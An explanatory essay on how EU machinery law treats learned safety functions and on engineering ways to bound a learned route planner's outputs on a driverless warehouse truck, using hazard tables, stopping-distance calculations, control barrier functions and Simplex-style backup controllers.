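The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the two entries cover a model that stops learning before delivery. TR 5469 allows only this kind of model in a safety function.

On the narrow reading, the entries cover only models that continue to learn in service, because a frozen model does not evolve. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports this reading. If the term covered every trained model, lawmakers could have written only "machine learning". The preamble also exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", which describes a model with fixed parameters.

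Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, reads the phrase more broadly. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* bases the test on a system's inherent adaptability, so a pre-trained model may qualify if it behaves adaptively in operation. Certification companies stand to gain from a wide scope, but the law's text gives this reading some support. To be exempt under the preamble, software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the rule a network uses to recognise a worker. Lawmakers also justified third-party assessment by citing the data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity of these systems, and a frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning.

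Adaptability, the test under the broad reading, is a poor one because an ordinary program could do the same as a frozen planner that picks a new route around a blocked aisle, and the preamble exempts ordinary programs. Under the narrow reading, a maker could avoid assessment by switching off learning and sending out a retrained model every month. The wording supports the narrow reading, but the stated purpose supports the broad one, so a cautious maker would plan for assessment by a notified body.

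The Commission has not settled the question. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group is drafting the Commission's guide to the regulation. In the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), the subgroup on AI safety functions reported a "wide variety of positions", and its leader had written a base text for the others to comment on. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibrations and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully agreed on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The guide will not be binding, so a court could read the phrase differently.

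The dispute also affects which Annex III duties apply, since those on movement space, recording and correction cover only self-evolving machines. On the narrow reading, the maker of a truck with a frozen planner would have none of these duties. The maker would still have to keep errors in the control logic from leading to hazardous situations, and bounding the planner's outputs is the most direct way to do that.

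### What changed in July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These were due to apply directly to AI in machinery, on top of the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, ended that plan by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk.

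The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which it adopts itself but the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect for products still in Section A. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what the requirements must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Rules on data and monitoring concern how a model behaves, so the delegated act will probably add more duties to predict behaviour to a regulation whose control-system rules rely heavily on bounding outputs.

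The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about eighteen months without these additions. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity.

The argument for the change was that it would reduce duplication. Lawmakers accepted that the two regulations might overlap. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Industry associations had made a related argument about cybersecurity, asking for some of the machinery rules to be delayed until the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in December 2027. The extent of the duplication is open to question. In the same preamble, the EU says the AI Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it, because they address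 risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable model behaviour.

The associations also asked for third-party assessment of AI to wait until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had settled the topic. In a paper written before Regulation 2026/1744, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to both postponements, but not to moving AI requirements into machinery law. Nobody could tell when the guide would be ready, so a delay tied to it would have no fixed end. ETUC added that notified bodies can obtain accreditation without harmonised standards, for example by demonstrating their procedures on test models. It also considers the regulation clear about self-evolving machines, but the disagreement among the people drafting the guide suggests otherwise.

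Regulation 2026/1744 does not delay the obligation to use a notified body for learned safety functions. Lawmakers left Annex I of the Machinery Regulation unchanged, so the obligation starts on 20 January 2027.

The delegated act may also matter for controllers that don't perform safety functions, because the AI Act has a wider definition of a safety component. Under the wording the European Union adopted in 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers explain that performance optimisation and automation are not safety functions. This helps the maker of a route planner argue that the planner's purpose is not to prevent or mitigate risks, but it doesn't address the danger from a failure. For that, the maker could show that separate limits keep a failed planner from endangering people or property.

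Under the AI Act's 2024 wording, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, so a planner in a self-assessed truck would probably not be high-risk. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe draft Commission guidelines on this classification, but the Commission published them in May 2026, before the definition changed.

### Two versions of the truck

Annex I does not list driverless trucks, so the maker of the version with a learned route planner and a conventional scanner and speed monitor can assess it without a notified body. If suppliers sell the scanner and the monitor separately, these may fall under Part B of that annex, but the suppliers are then responsible for the assessment.

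If the planner counts as self-evolving, the maker must also keep the truck within its movement space. The scanner and the monitor do not do this, because with nobody in its path, the truck could drive through an open door into the loading yard at a permitted 2.0 m/s. The maker therefore needs a further limit, such as a physical barrier or a position check that the planner cannot influence.

The second truck follows routes from an ordinary program, but a neural network that processes camera images replaces the scanner and so performs a safety function. Whether a notified body must assess the network depends on who sells it and on the meaning of "self-evolving".

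| Person detector | Frozen, narrow reading | Frozen on the broad reading, or still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Part B: notified body, unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Part A: notified body |
| Built into the truck by its maker | The truck maker's own assessment | Part A: notified body, for the detector only |

The dispute matters most for a detector that the truck maker develops in-house. For a separate device, the narrow reading may make little difference, because existing standards may not cover the requirements on AI. The European Commission is reviewing around 670 older machinery standards and plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not meet new requirements.

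The maker of a detector that keeps learning would also have to block every change that could lead to a hazardous situation, and would need to know in advance which changes those are. The maker can avoid this problem by freezing the model.

Under either reading, a truck that works among people without an enclosure needs devices intended to detect any person it could endanger. The European Union sets no acceptable rate of failures to detect people, so the truck maker, or the notified body if there is one, has to decide what rate is acceptable and what evidence would show that the truck meets it.

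## Identifying hazards when any output is possible

In the output-bounded approach, the analyst has to list everything the learned controller could make the machine do, including things nobody expects, and then use that list to work out which limits the machine needs. The procedure below adapts the ISO 12100 sequence, but its wording does not come from a standard.

### The procedure

1. List every channel, meaning every path by which the controller's output can reach the machine or its surroundings. Motors, steering and lifting gear are the obvious ones. Load release, set-points passed to conventional controllers, the choice of operating mode, and messages to doors, conveyors and other machines also belong on the list.
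2. For each channel, find the extreme values the hardware can produce and how fast it can move between them. These figures come from data sheets and measurements, never from training records.
3. Work out what happens if several channels take extreme values together, in an unfortunate order, or for a long time.
4. Match each result to a hazard and to the people it could reach, including cleaners, technicians and visitors.
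5. Write down the limit that would make the outcome tolerable, as a quantity somebody can measure. How to enforce it is a separate design task.

The number of possible outputs depends on the level at which the model controls the machine. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes language models that choose among skills a robot already has, and others that turn images and instructions into robot actions. A truck planner that picks one of twenty stored routes has far fewer outputs than one that sets wheel speed and steering angle. The analyst can consider only those twenty routes if the conventional program that drives them rejects any other output, but not otherwise. Even with that check, the planner could choose any of the twenty routes at any time and in any order.

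Guide words help analysts search each channel for extremes. Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) studied driverless delivery vans that a central computer moves around a depot in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. They asked what would happen if each function were lost, stronger than intended, weaker than intended or intermittent. Those four prompts can miss a command of the right size at the wrong moment, such as lowering a forklift's forks onto somebody's foot, so an analyst should add prompts for timing and direction.

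A product standard can also serve as a checklist. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, has separate clauses on braking, speed, battery charging, load handling, steering, stability, towing, fitted conveyors and warning systems, and on automatic, manual and maintenance modes. Some machines have no such list. The developers of an orchard vehicle described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) found no established standard for it and judged existing safety systems for autonomous industrial vehicles unsuitable for orchards, so they used ISO 13849-1 instead. With a loaded mass of 1.9 tonnes and a top speed of 3 m/s, their vehicle can collide with 8,550 J of kinetic energy, nearly twice the example truck's worst case.

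### No credit for training

At this stage, the analyst may rule out an output because the hardware cannot produce it or because something separate from the model blocks it, but never because the model has learned to avoid it. If even one entry relies on training, the analyst has to reopen the analysis whenever the maker retrains the model.

A milder form of this rule already applies to ordinary control systems. The supplier Omron's help page, *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*, summarises what IEC 61508 requires of designers who do not want to treat a control system as safety-related. They must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, or more than one failure in about eleven years of continuous running. They must also show that the control system achieves the rate they assumed, and determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure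 modes.

The makers of a learned controller may have neither a defensible failure rate nor a complete list of failure modes. An analyst who assumes that any output can occur at any time needs neither. This assumption is stricter than the IEC rule, which lets designers claim a modest failure rate if they can support it.

The ISO 12100 rule on the most severe harm that can "realistically" occur is open to interpretation. A developer could argue that a planner that has made a million good deliveries will not realistically speed up towards a worker. In the output-bounded approach, the truck, its load and the building determine what is realistic. A collision at 3.0 m/s is realistic because the motor can reach that speed on a level floor, but a collision at 10 m/s is not because the motor cannot go that fast.

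### The truck at 2.0 and 3.0 m/s

If the truck's 2.0 m/s limit exists only in the learned software, the analyst must use the drive's 3.0 m/s limit. The stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the total reaction time of 0.3 s and a the guaranteed deceleration of 1.5 m/s².

| Speed | Travel during reaction time | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
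| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 1.93 m | 2,000 J |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.90 m | 4,500 J |

Increasing the truck's speed by half, from 2.0 m/s to 3.0 m/s, doubles its stopping distance. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, under which a truck must stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. If the designers trusted the 2.0 m/s limit, they might give the scanner a field 1.93 m long. At 3.0 m/s, the truck would travel 0.90 m of that before the brakes took hold. It would slow only to about 2.4 m/s over the remaining 1.03 m and hit the person with roughly 2,950 J, more energy than it would carry at its intended top speed without braking.

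The analyst can specify either a top speed of 2.0 m/s, enforced by something other than the learned controller, or a detection field of at least 3.90 m, plus allowances for measurement error. The longer field needs no speed limit, but the truck would stop for every rack and pallet within four metres ahead, and it could still hit a person the scanner missed with 4,500 J of kinetic energy.

The calculation also shows why the procedure requires rates of change. The formula assumes that the truck holds its speed during the reaction time. This is true at 3.0 m/s on a level floor, because the drive cannot accelerate the truck any further. At 2.0 m/s, the truck could still be accelerating. If the drive can add 1 m/s every second, the truck reaches 2.3 m/s before the brakes take hold, and the stopping distance grows from 1.93 m to 2.41 m. A downhill ramp could push the truck beyond 3.0 m/s, so the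 limits of the machine have to state whether it may use ramps.

### The other channels

The next table extends the analysis to the rest of the truck, assuming it also has a load clamp, charges itself and exchanges messages with doors, conveyors and other trucks.

| Channel | Worst output | Hazard and people exposed | Required limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 3.0 m/s, or a start at any moment | Impact or crushing; anyone in the aisle | 2.0 m/s; no start with somebody in the truck's path |
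| Braking | Hardest braking at any moment | Load slides off; people in front | Load stays in place under the hardest braking |
| Steering | Full lock to either side at any speed | Truck or its tail hits somebody beside it; truck tips | Largest steering angle falls as measured speed rises |
| Forks | Full height while travelling, or lowering at any moment | Truck tips; crushed feet; people nearby | About 15 cm above the floor while travelling; lifting and lowering only with nobody at the forks |
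| Load release | Clamp opens on the move or at height | Falling load; people beside the truck | Release only at standstill, with the load resting on a surface |
| Scanner settings | Shortest field, or scanner muted, at top speed | Truck cannot stop in time; anyone ahead | Field set by measured speed and direction; 0.3 m/s while muted |
| Messages to other machines | Reports an occupied aisle as clear, or starts a conveyor | Impact or entanglement; people at the other machine | Other machine moves only if its own safeguards allow it |
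| Charging | Switches on exposed contacts | Electric shock; anyone who touches them | Contacts live only while truck and charger are connected |

Several of these limits are already rules for ordinary trucks. The fork height limit comes from warehouse regulations in *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test set for AI models that look for hazards in warehouse images. The rule on charging contacts is in *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI. The summary also reports that the load must stay within its set position in every operating mode, even during an emergency stop, and that a truck must begin to stop when it exceeds its rated speed.

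The scanner row is easy to miss because the learned controller does not move anything through it. ISO 3691-4 allows automatic selection of detection fields by speed, direction and load size. If the selection relies on the speed the planner has *requested*, the planner can request 0.5 m/s, receive a short field and then drive at 3.0 m/s. Muting the scanner is worse, because the truck then no longer detects people. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, a truck with muted person detection may travel at no more than 0.3 m/s, even with more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead. At that speed the example truck would carry 45 J and stop within 0.12 m. If the planner could mute the scanner without triggering this limit, the truck could travel at 3.0 m/s with a hundred times as much energy.

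The standard gives less guidance on steering. TÜV Rheinland counts 27 safety functions with minimum performance levels in the 2020 edition, including PL d for brake control and person detection, but none for steering. The edition also does not cover people who step sideways into the truck's path. Conversely, a learned planner can steer the truck into a worker standing still beside it. The analyst therefore has to cover the whole area the truck and its tail could sweep at full steering lock, and use the risk graph to choose a performance level for the steering limit.

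### Errors and how a reviewer finds them

Even careful analyses often miss channels. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed a driverless truck that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder of German motorways. They extracted its functions by hand from a written description and needed several rounds because they had overlooked some functions and defined others inconsistently. The depot analysis by Pandey and colleagues lists eight hazardous events, including loss of braking and unintended acceleration. The system also steers the vans, but the list has no separate entry for unintended steering, so a reader has to infer it from the entry on incorrect trajectories.

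A reviewer can find such gaps by starting from the truck itself rather than from the planner's purpose. The reviewer goes round the truck, notes every motor, valve, relay and network connection, and traces each one back to whatever can command it. Any path that leads to the learned controller but has no row in the table is a missed channel.

Sometimes the analyst lists the channel but mistakes a software setting for a limit. "Maximum speed 2.0 m/s" may be a line in the planner's configuration file, or a value in the motor controller that the planner can overwrite over the network. The reviewer should ask who can change the number and what would happen if the planner ignored it. A direct test is to lift the wheels off the ground, replace the planner with a short script that requests 3.0 m/s, and measure how fast the wheels turn.

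Other errors come from treating the rows one at a time. Suppose the truck's tightest turn has a radius of 2 m, its wheels are 0.4 m from the centre line, and the combined centre of gravity of the truck and load is 0.7 m high with the forks down and 1.2 m with them up. A truck turning at speed v with radius r has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. A rigid truck on a level floor tips when this exceeds g·b/h, where g is 9.81 m/s², b is the distance from the centre line to the wheels, and h is the height of the centre of gravity.

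| Speed on full lock | Forks | Sideways acceleration | Tips above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s | Down | 4.5 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | Stays upright |
| 2.0 m/s | Up | 2.0 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | Stays upright |
| 3.0 m/s | Up | 4.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | Tips |

Driving straight ahead at 3.0 m/s with the forks up does not tip the truck sideways either. No two of the three commands are enough to tip it that way, so an analyst who checked every pair would still miss the accident. A real truck would tip sooner because loads sway. The ISO draft requires designers to allow for such dynamic effects, and requires the control system to reduce risks from a lack of coordination between elements that can operate independently. A reviewer should be suspicious of any table that has a row for each channel but none for combinations of channels.

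A hazard can depend on the order of outputs as well as on which outputs occur together. For example, a planner that steers from side to side in time with a swaying load could tip the truck at a sideways acceleration that would be harmless in a steady turn.

An analyst who looks only for collisions will miss harm that builds up slowly. Wiggins and Hume's slides on hazard analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, give the example of a cleaning machine that spends too long on one section of carpet, although no single command is wrong. On the truck, a planner that brakes from 3.0 m/s every ten seconds puts an average of 450 W of heat into the brakes, if they absorb all the energy. If heat and wear reduced the deceleration from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s², the stopping distance from 2.0 m/s would rise from 1.93 m to 2.60 m, and the scanner field would be too short again even though the truck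 had kept to its speed limit. ISO requires designers to consider accumulated exposure and combined hazards. If no row in the table includes a duration, a count or a temperature, the analyst has probably left out slow harm.

The limits may also disappear when somebody changes the operating mode. A technician who teaches the truck a new route may walk beside it with the scanner muted, and a mechanic may bypass the speed monitor to test the drive. ISO requires designers to include such tasks in the risk estimate. Where work on a moving machine requires an open guard or a disabled protective device, the draft calls for a special control mode that meets four conditions at once:

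- it disables all other control modes;
- hazardous parts move only while the operator keeps a control actuated;
- they move only under reduced risk, for example at low speed;
- nobody can set off a hazardous movement by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or by accident.

On a truck that steers by camera, the last condition applies even when a technician in front of the lens waves at a colleague. The wave acts on a sensor, so the planner must not be able to move the truck in response.

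If the learned controller can choose the mode, that choice is also a channel. Stolte and colleagues set a separate safety goal to prevent unintended mode changes, and another to ensure that the display shows the actual mode. A reviewer can go through the table once for each mode and check whether each limit still applies.

An analyst can find further errors by redoing simple calculations. In the depot system, a van stops if its radio link fails for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this limit by stating that a van at 15 mph covers 10 m in that time, which is the range of its sensors. It would cover about 20 m. After the link fails, a van could therefore leave the area its sensors covered at that moment in about 1.5 seconds, half the time allowed before it starts to brake.

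### Whether worst cases condemn every machine

Engineers may object that this analysis makes every machine look unacceptable. A driverless truck would seem too dangerous to build if it might speed through a warehouse with its forks raised and its scanner muted, yet driverless trucks work among people every day.

Designers use the worst case to specify safeguards, not to predict how often the planner would issue a dangerous command, as the objection assumes. Ordinary machines look just as bad before safeguards are added. A circular saw without its guard would fail any assessment, and under the ISO draft, designers also estimate the initial risk before they apply any measure to reduce it. The machine is unacceptable only if the dangerous outcome remains after the designers have added the limits.

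For the motorway truck, Stolte and colleagues rated safety goals by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, a road-vehicle scale that runs from A to D, with D the strictest. At first, the goal of keeping the truck on the hard shoulder was rated D, which placed high demands on the sensors, control logic and actuators. They then considered steering errors up to full lock separately and introduced a limit on the steering angle. With the limit, a faulty truck would drift into traffic more slowly, giving other drivers more time to react. The limit was now rated D, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder dropped to B. The exact ratings are debatable, because Stolte and colleagues relied on expert judgement alone for severity and controllability. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), which discusses the same hazard, sets the limit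 on left lock at 3° when the truck follows the vehicle ahead. It also reclassifies the remaining hazard on the assumption that the limit is in place.

Worst-case ratings also differ between machines and sites. In the depot study, the limit on speed and acceleration has a rating of C where vans travel at 10 to 25 mph among unrestricted pedestrians. Where vans travel below 10 mph and access is restricted, the same limit has a rating of only A, and most of the other safety goals need no more than ordinary quality management.

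The objection still holds in part, because limits cost money. Somebody has to design, test and maintain a limit for each row of the truck's table, and a maker may pay for protection against commands the planner would never have issued. Analysts can reduce the cost by removing combinations that the hardware rules out. If the truck's battery cannot power the lift and the drive at full load together, that combination needs no safeguard. They can also rank the rows by severity, by how many people are exposed and by whether those people could get out of the way, but not by how likely the planner is to issue the command. The table for a given truck is the same whether the planner is good or bad, so a buyer who wants to know which of two planners will stop less often needs other evidence.

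## Designing a bound and showing that it holds

The designers now have to enforce the limits in the last column of the truck's hazard table. A limiting function is the safety function that keeps a machine inside its safe envelope, the set of states or commands from which the machine can still avoid harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 uses the term "supervision function" and mentions "safety cage" as another name for the arrangement.

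Designers can enforce a limit with anything from a steel stop to a program that predicts the truck's motion. More elaborate methods generally give the learned controller more freedom but depend on more assumptions about the machine, so it makes sense to start with the simplest and move on only if it restricts the controller too much.

### Stops, drive limits and fixed clamps

The simplest limit is mechanical, such as gearing that keeps the truck from exceeding 2.0 m/s, which is inherently safe design in ISO's sense. But if the designers use gearing to lower the top speed from 3.0 m/s, the same motor torque produces 50% more force at the wheels, so the truck would press harder on a worker it had pinned against a rack. The designers may have to limit the motor current as well.

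With its forks raised, the truck tips at a sideways acceleration of about 3.3 m/s², so at 3.0 m/s it must not turn on a radius below about 2.8 m. A steel stop on the steering could guarantee that, but it would limit the steering at every speed. The truck would lose its 2 m turning radius even when moving slowly, and might no longer be able to make the turns in the warehouse.

A clamp is a small conventional circuit or program between the learned controller and the drive. It could reduce every speed command above 2.0 m/s to 2.0 m/s, and a reviewer could check all of it. However, it limits only commands, so the truck could still exceed 2.0 m/s on a downhill ramp. The designers therefore also need a drive function that monitors the measured wheel speed.

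Fixed clamps restrict a machine much more when they must also prevent collisions. Suppose the truck must always be able to stop for a fixed obstacle that its scanner detects half a metre ahead. By the calculation below, it could then never exceed 0.85 m/s, and would take 71 seconds to drive down a 60 m aisle, compared with 30 seconds at 2.0 m/s. A good planner and a bad one would both drive at 0.85 m/s most of the time. ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that simple limits can inhibit a learned component so much that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", which removes the reason for using the component.

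They also warn about clamps that derive the permitted command from the current input alone. Such clamps are usually unsuitable for systems with dynamics, where safety depends on the machine's state and that state takes time to respond to a new command. Suppose a clamp allows 2.0 m/s while the nearest obstacle is more than a metre away, and otherwise sets the speed command to zero. The truck reaches the one-metre mark at full speed, and the clamp commands zero. That is the safest command available, but the truck travels another 0.6 m before the brakes take hold and hits the obstacle at about 1.67 m/s, with 1,400 J of kinetic energy. To prevent this, the limit must account for the truck's speed and how quickly it can slow down.

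### A safe envelope for the truck

Let d be the distance to a fixed obstacle straight ahead and v the truck's measured speed. With the reaction time t (0.3 s) and deceleration a (1.5 m/s²) from the earlier stopping-distance formula, an emergency stop would leave a distance of

h = d − v·t − v²/(2a)

The truck is inside its safe envelope as long as h ≥ 0. Setting h to zero and solving for v gives the highest safe speed at each distance:

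v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

This gives a speed limit of 0.85 m/s at 0.5 m, 1.34 m/s at 1.0 m and the full 2.0 m/s at 1.93 m or more. A truck with this limit can cross a clear aisle at full speed and slow down only when it approaches something.

People move, however. Suppose a worker walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s and does not look up. The truck needs t + v/a to stop, which is 1.63 s from full speed, and the worker covers 2.61 m in that time. Together with the truck's own 1.93 m, the required distance is about 4.5 m before any margins. With w for the walking speed, the envelope becomes

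h = d − v·t − v²/(2a) − w·(t + v/a)

| Distance ahead | Highest safe speed, fixed obstacle | Highest safe speed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.85 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.34 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s (speed limit) | 0.91 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s (speed limit) | 1.38 m/s |
| 4.55 m | 2.0 m/s (speed limit) | 2.0 m/s |

Under the cautious envelope, the truck treats everything ahead as a person who might walk towards it, so it has to slow down for every rack within four and a half metres. Below 0.48 m no speed above zero satisfies the condition, so the truck could never reach a pallet to lift it. The designers need an exception for the last half metre, such as a crawling speed with additional protection, or a detector that tells pallets from people. The detector would probably be learned, and the bound would then depend on it.

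The designers also have to subtract margins for measurement error and delay. If the scanner can misjudge a distance by 10 cm, the highest safe speed one metre from a fixed obstacle falls from 1.34 to 1.25 m/s. Delay matters more, because when the truck is at full speed, every extra tenth of a second between detection and braking adds 0.36 m to the distance it needs from an approaching worker. A faster scanner might therefore recover more of the truck's lost performance than a better planner would.

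### Barrier functions

The envelope defines which states are safe, but the designers still need a rule for which commands to allow. Control barrier functions provide one, and engineers can use them on machines with many more variables than the truck has.

Let x be the state of the machine, for example the truck's distance from an obstacle and its speed, and let u be the command, here the truck's acceleration. Engineers write the motion as

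ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the part of that change that happens without any command, and g(x) describes how the command alters it. The function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The barrier condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h(x) is the part of that rate due to f, and L_g h(x) is the effect of each unit of command. On the right, α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant gain γ > 0, which *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses. h is a control barrier function only if every state the guarantee covers has at least one available command that satisfies the condition.

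The condition lets h fall quickly while the machine is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it is there. A machine that starts inside the safe set therefore stays inside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves this for a closely related form of the condition. The proof applies to any sufficiently smooth controller that takes its commands from the permitted set, so it doesn't matter how a learned controller computed its proposal.

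A safety filter applies the condition by making the smallest possible correction. If the learned controller proposes u_nom, the filter solves this problem, as set out in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025):

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The expression ‖u − u_nom‖² is the squared distance between the corrected command u and the proposed command u_nom. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the closest command that does.

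For the truck and a fixed obstacle, the filter needs only one division. The distance shrinks at speed v, so the condition becomes

u ≤ (γh − v)/(t + v/a)

Suppose the truck is 3.0 m from a rack and moving at 2.0 m/s, so h is 1.07 m, and the planner commands a constant speed. With γ at 1 per second, the filter makes the truck brake at 0.57 m/s². With γ at 2 per second, it does not intervene yet. If the planner keeps commanding 2.0 m/s, the filter first intervenes 3.93 m from the rack with the lower gain and 2.93 m from it with the higher one.

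The gain therefore determines how early the filter intervenes and how hard it must brake later. Some filters do not offer that choice. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing set-based filters for industrial systems typically intervene only at the boundary. It proposes a filter with one parameter that sets how aggressively it intervenes.

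### Where the mathematics and the machine part company

The truck's formula gives too low a deceleration unless braking starts at once. At the boundary, with h at zero and the speed at 2.0 m/s, the result is 1.22 m/s², well within the 1.5 m/s² that the brakes guarantee. But a truck that waited 0.3 s and then braked at 1.22 m/s² would need 2.23 m to stop, and it has only 1.93 m. The designers can avoid this by ordering full braking at the boundary, or by calculating h for the position and speed the truck will have 0.3 s later.

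Disturbances cause a similar problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set, which extends beyond the original. If a sloping floor pushes the truck forward, it may overrun the calculated boundary, and the designers have to move the boundary back by at least the distance of the overrun.

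*Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) demonstrates this on a heavy robot arm. The researchers set the boundary a fixed margin inside the real wall and ceiling, and kept a second margin at each end of the actuators' travel. Their filter picks the permitted joint speeds closest to those requested, allowing for the arm's imperfect tracking of commands. These margins reduce the arm's working space.

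Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If a worker steps out from behind a rack one metre in front of the truck while it is moving at full speed, h drops to −0.93 m even if the worker then stands still, and the brakes cannot make up the shortfall. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list further weaknesses of barrier filters. Limited actuators or conflicting constraints can leave the optimisation without a solution, and some systems need an optimisation whose computing time is hard to bound. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off so rapidly that the actuators wear out.

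ISO/IEC TR 5469 also cautions that the safe sets are typically conservative, because barrier methods do not actively bring the machine back towards safer states. It suggests using the barrier to detect trouble and then switching to a conventional stabilising controller.

### Switching to a backup controller

The usual way to bound a learned controller's outputs is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the architecture as a way to limit the learned controller's authority without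 making the controller itself verifiable.

On the truck, the backup controller could brake in a straight line to a stop. The monitor then has to check whether the backup could still stop the truck in time if the planner stayed in control for one more cycle. At full speed, the truck could travel another 0.2 m in a 0.1 s cycle, so the monitor has to switch at 2.13 m from a fixed obstacle. If it waited until 1.93 m, the truck might already have passed that point by the next check.

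Braking to a standstill is an easy backup to analyse. Other machines need a backup that keeps them moving or balanced, and engineers have to calculate its region of attraction, the set of states from which it reliably recovers. The monitor may switch too late if they overestimate this region, and it switches unnecessarily if they underestimate it. Nesti and colleagues tested this approach on an inverted pendulum, using an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. After a switch, the monitor returned control to the neural network only when the index fell below 0.1. Without a gap between the switching and return thresholds, the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

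Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion than switching between them, but it can produce an unsafe command from two safe ones. For example, if the planner steers left around a pallet and the backup steers right, either command alone would miss the pallet, but their average would drive the truck into it. Jäger and colleagues list this kind of cancellation as one reason blended control is hard to prove safe.

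Designers can also have the machine calculate all the states it could reach in the next few seconds, and repeat this in every control cycle. This makes the bound less restrictive, because each calculation covers only the present situation. However, the calculation takes a lot of computing, and if the result arrives after the deadline, the machine has no valid check for that cycle.

### What happened on real machines

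Nesti and colleagues tested a rover that can reach about 3 m/s, the same speed as the truck's drive. A small neural network drove it through a 20 m corridor, using distances from a lidar, a laser range sensor. A conventional monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged the stop. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor.

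To test the front zones, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to top speed and let the rover drive at a wall, and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover during a normal run, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor repeatedly capped the rover's speed, and the rover swerved more but finished the course without a safety stop.

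The side zones are less convincing. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and zones large enough for the worst case would have caused many false stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They justified this by noting that the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. A bound that relies on the output range of the controller it is meant to restrain fails when that range changes. The rover would have needed a separate 1 m/s cap in the narrow corridor, which would have cut its top speed there by two thirds.

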